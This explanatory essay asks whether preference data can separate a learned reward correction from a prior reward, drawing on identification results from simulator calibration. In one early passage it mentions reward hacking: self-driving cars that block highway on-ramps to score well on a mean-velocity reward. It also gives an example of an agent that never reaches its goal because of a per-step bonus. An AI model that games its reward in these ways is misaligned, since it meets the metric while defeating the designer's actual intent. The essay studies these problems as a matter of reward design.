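# Can a Learned Correction to a Prior Reward Be Separated from the Prior?

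## What does it mean to split a reward into a prior and a correction?

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what the system does. The system, usually called an agent, might be a robot controller or a chatbot. At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, moves to a new state s′ and receives the reward r(s, a, s′). It chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

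The reward function matters a lot, and people are not very good at writing one down. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a designer who wants smooth traffic and rewards mean velocity. Self-driving cars can then score well by blocking highway on-ramps.

One way around this is to ask people to compare instead. A person watches two trajectories, or reads two responses to the same prompt, and picks the better one. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that makes those picks likely. For that it needs some rule that connects rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

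P(A preferred to B) = σ(κ · [r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the return of trajectory A, or the score of response A. The factor κ is the choice sensitivity, which converts a reward difference into log-odds of preference. With κ = 1, a lead of 1 in reward gives a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. With κ = 5, a lead of 1 gives more than 99%. When κ is close to zero, the person chooses almost at random.

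Papers treat κ differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in effect set it to 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it an inverse temperature. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, divide by a temperature equal to 1/κ. Doubling every reward and halving κ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so they fix the scale by convention, requiring the weights in their reward to be non-negative and sum to one.

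The formula also contains only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing observable, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If no chain of comparisons connects one group of options to another, the data also don't determine the relative level of the two groups. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies this classical result to reward learning.

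Bradley-Terry makes a fairly strong assumption about people. It implies that odds multiply, so if A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, then A must beat C four to one. Real choices may not follow this rule, and some people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fitting the model to such choices still produces a score. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it is the score whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, averaged over the comparison distribution (how often each pair appears in the data). So when the model is wrong, the learned reward depends partly on which pairs people were shown.

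### Starting from a guess

Learning a reward from comparisons alone throws away whatever the designer already knew. The alternative is to start from a prior reward r0, available before anyone collects a single preference, and to learn only a correction g that goes on top:

r = r0 + g

Put this total reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and the log-odds of a choice split the same way:

log-odds of A over B = κ · [r0(A) − r0(B)] + κ · [g(A) − g(B)]

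The correction, g, only has to account for the difference between the choices the prior predicts and the choices people make. Many papers therefore call g the residual.

The main attraction of this split is that it should require fewer human comparisons, which are expensive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the correction may be much simpler than the full reward. A hand-written reward can produce terrible behaviour while being wrong about only a few transitions. The velocity reward, for example, might need little more than a penalty for parking on an on-ramp. The designer also has to supply only one function, whereas a Bayesian method would require a probability distribution over possible functions.

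The other advantage of the split is that it preserves the knowledge already in the prior. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) leave the prior unchanged and train a neural network to learn the correction. They add that a robot with a half-decent prior heads roughly toward its goal from the start, so the people comparing its attempts have something sensible to judge.

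"Prior" covers some quite different arrangements, though, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

The simplest prior r0 is a frozen function. Cao and colleagues list three sources for one: a formula written by hand (such as minus the distance from the gripper to the object, minus the distance from the object to the goal), code that a language model writes from a task description, or a reward that an algorithm infers from expert demonstrations. The source doesn't affect the mathematics, as long as r0 stays fixed while the correction g trains.

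In other systems the prior is a formula with adjustable weights. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) builds a driving reward from four hand-coded features (lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance), each with its own weight, plus one feature computed by a neural network. It first fits the four weights to the driver's choices between pairs of trajectories, then trains both the network and the weights on the same choices. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) also lets a language model rewrite the formula itself, keeping whichever candidate agrees with the most preference labels, while a neural network trained on preferences supplies the rest of the reward. In these designs r0 is a family of functions, and preferences help choose both a member of the family and the correction to it.

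The prior can also be a pretrained network. The reward models behind chatbots usually start as language models, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes, and developers then train them further on comparisons. Nobody writes down a separate g, and the training on comparisons changes the same weights that held the prior.

A pretrained model can also act as a prior through its probabilities. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a reward g and adds a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model that training started from. The best possible policy π is then proportional to π_ref · exp(g/β). Taking logarithms gives

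β log π(y|x) = β log π_ref(y|x) + g(x, y) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

This is again a prior plus a correction, with the reference policy's log-probabilities in place of r0. It also works in reverse. For any two models, under mild conditions, β times the log-ratio of their probabilities is a reward that would have turned one into the other. Christian and colleagues use this implicit reward to compare language models. It, too, includes a free term for each prompt.

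### Existence is cheap, uniqueness is not

Any true reward r can be written as a prior r0 plus a correction g, by setting g = r − r0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that they can write the true reward this way "without loss of generality". This works even if the prior is useless or has all its signs reversed, so the existence of a correction is no evidence that the prior was any good. Writing the reward as r0 + g is informative only if g is restricted. For instance, the network of Cao and colleagues outputs values between −1 and 1, so it cannot fully correct an error larger than 1 in magnitude at a single step.

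The main question is whether only one correction fits, which econometrics calls a question of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many meanings, defines a quantity as identifiable, roughly, if unlimited data of the kind you have would leave only one possible value for it under your model's assumptions. If two different values would generate the same data, they are observationally equivalent, and the quantity is not identifiable.

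Being unidentifiable is a different problem from having too few labels. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes between what one can learn from data and how to learn it. Going from fifty comparisons to five thousand improves a noisy estimate, but it doesn't make an unidentifiable quantity any less ambiguous.

Their version of the definition suits rewards well because it applies to whole functions and to any single piece of a model. It starts with a set of possibilities, here every combination of r0, g and κ that the designer is willing to consider. One map takes each possibility to what one could observe, here the preference probability for every pair in the comparison distribution. A second map takes each possibility to the quantity of interest, here g. The correction is identifiable when any two possibilities that give the same observations also have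 the same g.

Whether preferences identify the correction g depends on the set-up. The answer can change if we ask about the total reward, or about g(A) − g(B), instead of g. It can also change if we freeze r0 or limit the form g may take. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, so the question has no answer until we state the assumptions.

Here is a case where they don't. An engineer thinks faster trips are better, so writes the prior r0 = w × speed, with the weight w to be estimated from the data. There are three trips, and the third ends in a crash. We set κ = 1.

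| Trip | Speed | r0 if w = 1 | g if w = 1 | r0 if w = 2 | g if w = 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| C (crash) | 3 | 3 | −3 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Both versions predict that people choose B over A 73% of the time, A over C 73%, and B over C 88%. The version with w = 1 suggests that the engineer was right about speed and people objected only to the crash. The version with w = 2 suggests that people also mark every trip down for going fast. Even a million more comparisons of these trips would not favour either version, because any amount of w × speed can move from the prior into the correction without changing their sum.

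*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific models that add a neural network to a physical formula. The network is flexible enough to fit the data by itself, whatever values the formula's parameters take. Statisticians have had a related problem with simulators since 2001.

### Separate in what sense?

Separating the correction from the prior could mean subtracting r0 from the total reward to get g. This is possible with a frozen prior, and g is often a separate network stored in its own file. With adjustable weights, one first has to decide whether r0 is the formula as the engineer first wrote it or the formula after fitting. If the engineer started at w = 1 and the fit ended at w = 2, those two choices give the two different g columns in the table. With a pretrained reward model, one can keep a copy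 of the starting network and compare scores before and after training. But a plain language model outputs probabilities over words, not rewards, so someone has to choose how to convert them before subtracting.

The question could instead be about uniqueness, or identifiability. Subtraction always returns some function, but another training run with an equally good fit might return a different one. Skalse and colleagues point out that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. Both versions in the table have the same total, so they train the same driver. The ambiguity matters only when someone wants to interpret g by itself.

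A third question is whether g shows what the preferences contributed, which is usually why people read it. Even a unique correction can be a poor guide to this. Suppose a thousand comparisons all bear out the prior. Then g is zero and carries no trace of the labels, although the designer learned something valuable from them. Or suppose κ is known and people turn out to care about everything in the engineer's formula exactly twice as much as the formula assumed. Then r = 2r0, so g = r0, and the correction is a copy of the prior. An auditor who opened g would find the engineer's whole formula and might credit all of it to the people who gave the labels, when the labels added only a single number. The network also computes g for options that nobody compared, and its values there come from the architecture, the starting weights and any penalties used in training.

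Conversely, g may not be unique even though its contribution is still partly visible. In the table, g(A) − 2g(B) + g(C) is −3 in both versions, and changing w or adding a constant to g would not affect it. That −3 is the penalty for the crash, the only part of the choices that no weight on speed could reproduce.

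## Why could statisticians not separate a simulator's parameters from its errors?

The weight on speed was ambiguous because a flexible correction could offset any change to it. Scientists have the same problem when they fit a simulator to measurements. A simulator is a program that predicts how a real system behaves, usually by solving equations from physics. Many simulators need numbers that nobody can measure directly.

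Tuo and Wu (2015) give the example of spot welding in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*. A machine presses two metal sheets together under a load and runs a current through them, which melts the metal where they touch and leaves a small weld. The operator chooses the load and the current, and can measure the weld afterwards. A simulator of the process takes the load and the current as inputs, x, but it also needs the electrical resistance between the sheets, which the experiment doesn't reveal. An engineer can try different resistances until the simulated welds match the real ones. This is called calibration, and the resistance is a calibration parameter, θ.

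Calibration is difficult because a simulator is never perfect, even with the right value of θ. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, lists some reasons: the science may be wrong or incomplete, the code may have bugs, and the numerical solution may be inaccurate. If an engineer adjusts θ until the outputs match the observations, the resulting value will partly compensate for these errors.

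Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that includes the simulator's errors in the model. They wanted predictions that allowed for the remaining uncertainty about θ and corrected for the simulator's errors at its best setting. They tried the method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia and on a simulated nuclear accident. Their framework is now standard, and the textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* calls it canonical.

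### The model, step by step

Kennedy and O'Hagan's model, in its usual modern form, is

measurement at x = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here f(x, θ) is the simulator's output. The discrepancy function δ(x) is the difference between the real process, ζ(x), and the simulator's output at setting θ, so ζ(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x). The noise is measurement error with an average of zero. If someone repeats a measurement at the same x, the noise changes but δ(x) doesn't.

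The original version multiplied the simulator by an unknown scale factor ρ, so that ζ(x) = ρ f(x, θ) + δ(x). *A review on computer model calibration* (Sung and Tuo, 2024) notes that most later papers set ρ to 1. This loses little generality, because one can always treat ρ as another calibration parameter, as Tuo and Wu do.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution over the unknowns and updates it using the data. Statisticians call the starting distribution a prior and the updated one a posterior. (This kind of prior is not a prior reward. The counterpart of the prior reward r0 is the simulator f, and the counterpart of the correction g is δ.)

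A prior for θ is a distribution over numbers, but δ is a function, so its prior must be a distribution over functions. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. To specify a Gaussian process, a modeler chooses a mean function, often zero everywhere, and a covariance function, or kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs.

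A common choice makthe correlation between δ(x) and δ(x′) equal to exp(−(x − x′)²), which is 0.99 for inputs 0.1 apart, 0.37 for inputs 1 apart, and 0.02 for inputs 2 apart. Functions drawn from this distribution are smooth curves that rise and fall around zero. Other kernel settings make them move further from zero or fluctuate faster.

To fit the model, statisticians run the simulator at every measured input with a candidate θ and subtract its outputs from the measurements. They then calculate how probable these differences would be if they came from the Gaussian process plus noise, and multiply by the prior probability of θ. Repeating this for many candidates gives the posterior for θ. To predict a new measurement, they add the simulator's output to a smooth curve fitted through the differences, and average over the plausible values of θ. If the simulator is too slow to run this often,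 they can replace it with a second Gaussian process fitted to a limited number of runs.

### For every θ, some δ fits perfectly

Suppose we had unlimited measurements and knew the real process ζ(x) exactly over the whole range of inputs. Pick any θ, however absurd, and set

δ(x) = ζ(x) − f(x, θ)

This is the same subtraction that produces a correction for any prior reward. It makes every θ fit perfectly, so the fit alone can't rule any of them out.

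Therefore, only the priors distinguish one θ from another. O'Hagan explains that many pairs of θ and δ are equally good, and that the priors determine the weight each pair gets. The problem can get worse in simulators with many parameters, because different settings of θ may produce almost identical outputs even without a discrepancy.

Kennedy and O'Hagan warned in their original paper that it is "dangerous to interpret the estimates of θ" as the true physical values. Sung and Tuo, who quote this warning, trace the first account of the identification problem to the published discussion of that paper.

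How much this matters depends on what θ is for. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters, which have no true value and only make the simulator fit better, from physical parameters, which are properties of the world. People may want to know a physical parameter, such as the resistance in the welding example, for its own sake, and an estimate of it can miss the true value.

### A machine with friction

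O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows how large the miss can be, using an example from a study with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. A simple machine turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line, βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work without losses. The true value of β is 0.65. The real machine has friction, so it actually produces

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

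At x = 1 the machine does 0.62 units of work, close to the ideal 0.65. At x = 6 it does 3.0 units, compared with an ideal 3.9. Although the real process is not a straight line, β still has a clear meaning as the slope of the curve at zero, where friction is negligible.

The table gives O'Hagan's estimates of β when the engineer ignores friction and fits a straight line through the origin. Standard deviations are in brackets.

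| Range of effort measured | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

More data make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the true value is about 17 standard deviations from the estimate.

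The limit also depends on where the engineer measured. Work per unit of effort is 0.65 / (1 + 0.05x), which falls from 0.65 near x = 0 to 0.50 at x = 6. The fitted slope is an average of these ratios over the measured range, weighted toward large x. Measuring the same machine at higher effort therefore gives a lower β.

O'Hagan's other example involves an object in a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object heats up and then cools down. The simulator has two parameters, one for the initial heating rate and one for the cooling. O'Hagan again ignored the simulator's errors and fitted the simulator to 91 measurements taken up to time 1. The estimated heating rate was 10.57, fairly near the true 10, but the predicted peak temperature was 19.4 at time 5.0, when the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. Using measurements up to time 4 brought the predicted peak close to the truth, at 11.9 and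 time 2.5, but moved the estimated heating rate further from its true value, to 12.77.

### Adding a discrepancy term

According to O'Hagan, adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine, with a zero-mean Gaussian process as its prior, makes the posterior for β much wider. Extra data no longer concentrate the posterior on a wrong value, but they don't make it any narrower either, and it still misses the true value of 0.65.

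A few values of the discrepancy δ help explain the miss. Each of the last three columns below lists the values of δ that would make one slope fit the machine perfectly.

| Effort x | Work done | δ if β = 0.65 | δ if β = 0.565 | δ if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.054 | +0.219 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.052 | +0.382 |
| 3 | 1.696 | −0.254 | +0.001 | +0.496 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.093 | +0.567 |

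The true slope requires a discrepancy that is negative everywhere and keeps growing in magnitude. With a slope of 0.565, the discrepancy stays within 0.1 of zero and changes sign. Other things being equal, a zero-mean Gaussian process gives small departures from zero a higher probability than large ones, which counts against the true slope. O'Hagan argues more generally that the estimate of a physical parameter will be biased unless the real discrepancy is of the kind that the prior makes likely.

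Interpolation can still work when the parameter and the error cannot be separated. O'Hagan used measurements between x = 0 and x = 4 to predict the work done at x = 1.5. The prediction was good and improved with more data, because the data determine the sum βx + δ(x) within that range, however it is divided between the two terms.

Predicting at x = 6 is extrapolation, and extra measurements between 0 and 4 didn't help. The prediction interval was wide, and the prediction was still acceptable at x = 6 but got worse further out. The correlation between δ at a new input and δ at the measured inputs fades with distance. Far from the data, the Gaussian process therefore returns to its mean of zero, and the prediction comes from the simulator alone.

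By the same formulas, the real machine would do 6.5 units of work at x = 20, while a straight line with slope 0.565 predicts 11.3. A line with the true slope is even further off, predicting 13. So learning β correctly is not enough for extrapolation, because one also has to know how δ behaves where nobody has measured it.

### What the engineer knows about friction

The remedy in this example is to give the model a better idea of what the discrepancy looks like. An engineer knows that zero effort produces zero work, that friction hardly matters at very low effort, and that losses grow as the machine works harder. O'Hagan turns this knowledge into four constraints on the Gaussian process:

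- δ(0) = 0
- δ′(0) = 0, where δ′ is the slope of δ
- δ′(0.5) < 0
- δ′(1.5) < 0

These constraints help determine β, mainly through the condition that δ′(0) = 0. Since ζ(x) = βx + δ(x), the slope of the real process at zero is β + δ′(0), which this condition reduces to β. Anyone who knew the real curve near zero would therefore know β exactly. The condition δ(0) = 0 does not narrow down β by itself, because every candidate line already passes through the origin.

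The inequalities also narrow the range of β. If δ has a negative slope at 0.5, β must be larger than the slope of the real curve there, which is about 0.62. This rules out 0.605, 0.565 and 0.529, the three values estimated from unlimited data without a discrepancy term.

None of this came from the measurements, however. A different engineer, who believed that the machine also lost work at very low effort, would have to drop δ′(0) = 0 and lose the exact answer. Even with the right constraints, an engineer needs measurements near zero, because the condition at zero helps little when the data start at x = 2. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation requires even more prior knowledge than estimating β.

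### Where the estimate of θ ends up

If the data don't determine θ, what does the method's estimate converge to? Tuo and Wu answered this for a simplified version of the model. They assume that

- the simulator is quick enough to run at any input and setting;
- the measurements have no noise;
- ρ = 1, and δ comes from a zero-mean Gaussian process whose correlation function is known, so that only its overall variance has to be estimated;
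- the estimate of θ is the maximum-likelihood value, with no prior on θ.

They also require the leftover curve ζ(x) − f(x, θ) to be smooth enough for the chosen kernel at every θ. As the measurements fill in the whole range of inputs, the estimate then converges to

θ′ = the θ that minimises ‖ζ − f(·, θ)‖ in the norm set by the kernel

provided that only one θ does so. Sung and Tuo report that a later result, from 2020, reaches a similar conclusion for noisy measurements. The theorem concerns the single best estimate, so it doesn't conflict with O'Hagan's finding that the whole posterior can stay wide.

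A norm measures the size of a function. The familiar L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the function's squared values over all inputs. The norm in the theorem, called the native norm, roughly measures how implausible the function would be as a draw from the Gaussian process.

To see how it works, break the leftover curve into a set of standard patterns, starting with a gentle hump and becoming more and more wiggly. The kernel assigns each pattern a positive number λ, which is large for patterns that are common in draws from the process and close to zero for rare ones. If the curve contains an amount c₁ of the first pattern, c₂ of the next and so on, then

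L2 norm squared = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

native norm squared = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + c₃²/λ₃ + …

Because the λs shrink towards zero, even a small ripple can have a very large native norm. The estimate therefore minimises a mixture of size and wiggliness, and the kernel sets the balance between them. Changing the kernel generally changes θ′, even with unlimited data. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) describes this as a change in the "target parameter values", the values that the method estimates.

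Tuo and Wu constructed an example in which the effect is large. A simulator has three possible settings. The first has a large, gently varying error with an L2 norm of about 4.5. The second has an equally large error with a different shape. The third has a small, wavy error, sin 2πx, with an L2 norm of 1. At 11 evenly spaced inputs, the quantity that the method minimises was 12.6 for the first setting, 57.9 for the second and 17,979 for the third. The method therefore selected the first setting, although the third was closer to reality across the range. Estimating the kernel width from the data, within the limits Tuo and Wu tried, led to the same choice.

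Whether this choice is a mistake depends on how we define the right θ. Tuo and Wu concede that one could define θ′ as the true value, which would make the method consistent by definition. They reject this because Kennedy and O'Hagan described calibration as adjusting the parameter until the simulator's outputs fit the data, and the first setting fits badly. They prefer to define the target as the θ with the smallest L2 error, which has a clear meaning but not necessarily a physical one. For the simple machine with effort spread evenly from 0.1 to 4, this definition gives 0.565 again.

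### Why the predictions survive

*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) proves that a badly chosen θ does not ruin predictions for new inputs within the region that the measurements cover.

Their result for noiseless data limits the prediction error at any input in the region:

prediction error ≤ C · hᵛ · (the largest norm of ζ − f(·, θ) over all allowed θ)

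Here h is the greatest distance from any input in the region to the nearest measurement. The exponent v describes how smooth the kernel is, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on θ. With v = 2, halving h cuts the bound to a quarter. Since the bound holds even for the worst allowed θ, the predictions converge to the real process as h shrinks, even if the estimate of θ never gets near the physical value.

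For any θ, the fitted δ is a smooth curve through the leftovers, so the simulator and δ together pass through every measurement. As the gaps between measurements shrink, the sum of simulator and δ has less room to be wrong. Tuo and Wu also prove that the predictions converge when the measurements are noisy. Both proofs assume a fast simulator and Matérn kernels, though Tuo and Wu expect the conclusion to hold for other kernels.

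The proof also shows that calibrating θ doesn't make the predictions converge at a faster rate than fitting a smooth curve without a simulator. But the bound for a single θ is proportional to the native norm of the leftover curve δ, and θ′ minimises this norm. The method therefore ends up with the θ that makes δ easiest to learn, which is useful for prediction but may have little to do with physics.

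Tuo and Wu also point out that the leftover curve at any stated θ can be recovered, even though the true discrepancy can't be, because it depends on the true θ. An engineer who decides in advance that β is 0.65 can learn the matching δ as precisely as the data allow. The ambiguity arises only when θ and δ must both be estimated from the same measurements.

### Where the field stands

Statisticians still use the model. Sung and Tuo list applications in fields including nuclear physics, climate science, epidemiology and robotics, and say the method predicts well. *Discrepancy models with GPs*, a chapter of a physics course, bases most of its discussion on the 2001 paper and the paper by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan. The research on identification that Sung and Tuo review mostly adds assumptions, for instance by redefining θ through the L2 norm or requiring δ to be orthogonal to the simulator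 in some sense.

In September 2026, Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues, in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*, still called the confounding of θ and δ "a fundamental difficulty in calibration", because the data inform only the sum of the simulator's output and δ. To find out whether and where a simulator needs a discrepancy term, they mixed two models, one with δ and one without, and estimated each model's weight. Requiring δ to be orthogonal to the simulator hardly changed the results, and they caution that some confounding may remain.

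They also describe an ambiguity between δ and the noise. If δ can vary very quickly from one input to the next, it looks just like measurement error. They avoid the worst of this by ruling out extremely rapid variation in δ in advance, which is another assumption that can't come from the data.

The measurements can also be discrete. Sung and Tuo describe versions of the model for counts, such as the number of photons reaching a detector, and calibration methods for yes-or-no outcomes. For counts, a function converts f(x, θ) + δ(x) into an expected count. The Bradley-Terry formula similarly converts differences in r0 + g into probabilities.

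## What do preferences settle about a correction to a fixed prior?

Suppose a developer freezes the prior reward r0 and knows the choice sensitivity κ. Nothing then plays the part of the resistance in the welding example, because the prior has no unknown settings. The developer can compute r0 for any option and work out the rest from people's choices. If L is the log-odds with which people choose A over B, then

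g(A) − g(B) = L/κ − [r0(A) − r0(B)]

Suppose the prior reward is one point higher for A than for B and κ is 1, but people split evenly between them. Then L is 0, so the correction must be exactly one point higher for B than for A.

In this easy case, g is exactly as well determined as the total reward r. If two total rewards fit the data equally well, subtracting the same r0 from both gives two corrections that differ by the same amount. Fixing the prior therefore neither adds nor removes ambiguity, and preferences leave the total reward ambiguous in several ways.

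### What stays open when κ is known

Preferences among several responses to the same prompt determine the corrections to their rewards up to an additive constant. A correction of +3 to response A is therefore meaningful only relative to the correction to another response.

Preferences between trajectories determine the correction less fully, because people judge a whole sequence and the reward for it can be divided among the steps in different ways. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for handing over a parcel. Under a second rule, it earns 4 points for picking the parcel up and 6 for handing it over, and loses 4 if its shift ends with the parcel still on board. Every complete shift has the same total under both rules. If the first rule is the prior, and the prior is right, a correction of zero fits people's choices between shifts. A correction of +4 for pick-ups, −4 for deliveries and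 −4 for ending a shift with the parcel on board fits them equally well, but an auditor who read it might conclude that people dislike deliveries.

This is potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to 4 while the robot carries a parcel and 0 otherwise. Shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each step. Over n steps, the terms in the middle cancel and leave

extra return = γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

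The first term disappears if the trajectory runs forever, because γⁿ shrinks to zero, or if it ends in a terminal state, where Φ is zero by definition. If Φ also has the same value in every starting state, all full trajectories gain or lose the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the change.

Shaping doesn't change the optimal policies, so it makes no difference to an agent that is trained and used in the same environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with rewards inferred from people's actions, describes a similar family of equivalent rewards and warns that they can predict different behaviour in a new environment. These rewards depend only on the state and the action, like the correction that Cao and colleagues train. Such a reward can include the next state's potential only by encoding where each action leads. If the same action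 leads somewhere else in the new environment, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

Skalse and colleagues worked out which ambiguities in r remain after several kinds of comparison, assuming a finite environment, a known discount factor and unlimited data. Every ambiguity in r is also an ambiguity in g, so their results apply to the correction. In the table, "noisy" choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known κ, and shaping requires Φ to have the same value in all starting states.

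| What people compare | What stays open in the reward |
|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, noisy choices | Impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories, noisy choices | Shaping; unreachable transitions |
| Fragments of any length, error-free choices | At least the overall scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero; impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories, error-free choices | At least shaping, the overall scale and unreachable transitions |
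| Lotteries over full trajectories, error-free choices | Shaping, the overall scale and unreachable transitions |

Noisy choices between fragments determine almost everything about the correction, including the constant. This result relies on letting fragments have any length, so a person might have to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The log-odds of that choice are κ times the reward for the step. Ordinary datasets don't include such comparisons, because people watch two clips of equal length.

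The table also shows that, surprisingly, people who make mistakes are more informative than people who don't. Under Bradley-Terry, we can infer the size of the reward difference between two options from how often people choose the worse one, whereas error-free choices only give us the order.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the distance between the values of outcomes matters. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe. In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss. Suppose the prior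 values the win at 9 when its true value is 11. A correction of zero fits every preference label, but it leaves the agent turning down a gamble it should take.

Noise in people's choices would solve this in principle. With κ = 1, people would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. But few datasets are large enough to measure error rates that low, so even an identifiable correction can be impractical to estimate.

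Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which behavior is best without changing how well the reward fits people's preferences between clips of equal length. Suppose the task is to reach a goal, and the prior gives −1 per step so that the agent hurries. A correction of +2 per step adds 20 points to every ten-step clip, so the reward fits people's choices between those clips as well as before. But the agent now earns +1 for each step before the goal, so it does best by never reaching it. Knox and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever episodes vary in length and the compared clips don't. They suggest that this partly explains why researchers often make all episodes the same length.

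They also point out that comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor, and the best-known applications to language models treat a whole response as a single step. Not knowing the discount factor doesn't make g ambiguous, but the same r0 + g can call for different behaviour under different discount factors.

All these results assume that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues think people pay more attention to the quality of the decisions, so they propose a model based on regret, the expected return that the actions in a clip gave up compared with optimal ones. This model predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than the sum of rewards did. They also prove that regret-based preferences identify a reward with the right optimal policies, even when people make no errors.

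That guarantee covers behaviour but doesn't make g unique, since shaping leaves regret unchanged. Under the regret model, the log-odds also no longer split into a prior part and a correction part. Regret depends on the best policy for the total reward, so the regret under r0 + g isn't the regret under r0 plus the regret under g.

If people judge by regret but a developer fits the usual model, even a perfect prior will receive a correction. If −1 per step is exactly right in the goal task, a step toward the goal has no regret, and a step away has a regret of 2 because the agent has to walk back. To match people's choices, the total reward must be 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away, apart from a constant. The correction is then +1 for a step toward the goal and −1 for a step away. This is only shaping, so the agent still heads for the goal, but the correction looks as if people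 had asked for a progress bonus.

### Where nobody compared anything

No comparison can include impossible or unreachable transitions, so preferences can't determine the correction g on them. Real datasets also leave out most of the things an agent could do, and there too something other than the preferences has to determine g.

One candidate is a penalty on large corrections. Cao and colleagues derive one by starting from a normal distribution over total rewards, centred on the prior. Finding the most probable reward then means minimising

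preference loss + g² / (2σ²)

where σ is the width of that distribution. If g could take a separate value for every option, an option that nobody compared would appear only in the penalty. Its best correction would be zero, and its total reward would be r0. This is how a Gaussian-process discrepancy behaves far from the measurements, where the prediction comes from the simulator alone.

In practice, however, Cao and colleagues drop the penalty and rely on the network's cap, which keeps the correction between −1 and 1. The cap doesn't pull values toward zero, so in a state that nobody compared, the correction can be anything in that range, depending on how the network extrapolates. The total reward stays near the prior at each step, but their robot-arm tasks last 500 steps, so corrections in unfamiliar states could in principle add up to almost 500 points in an undiscounted return.

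Even when the total does revert to the prior, we can't tell from g alone whether people agreed with the prior or nobody asked them. Telling these apart requires the list of comparisons as well as the reward model.

Preference datasets for language models can contain very few comparisons per prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, counted the comparisons in two public datasets after removing ties. HelpSteer2 had 6,765 prompts, and all but one had a single pair of responses. HelpSteer3 had 22,756 prompts, of which 22,112 had a single pair. A single pair fixes only the difference in reward between its two responses, so the correction to a third response to the same prompt depends entirely on what the network has generalised from other prompts.

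Generalising from the compared responses to others can be legitimate if the correction has a simple form. Shen and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their comparisons determine every weight, relative to the temperature, as long as the feature differences between compared responses span the feature space. With four features, four pairs with linearly independent feature differences would be enough if one knew the exact choice probabilities. But if the two responses in every pair were equally long, no number of pairs would determine the weight on length. So the same dataset might completely determine a four-feature correction but leave a large neural network undetermined almost everywhere.

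### What an unknown κ does to the correction

So far κ has been known, which it almost never is. Without it, good coverage gives us the function

h = κ(r0 + g)

up to a constant, because the differences in h are the log-odds of people's choices. Rearranging gives

g = h/κ − r0

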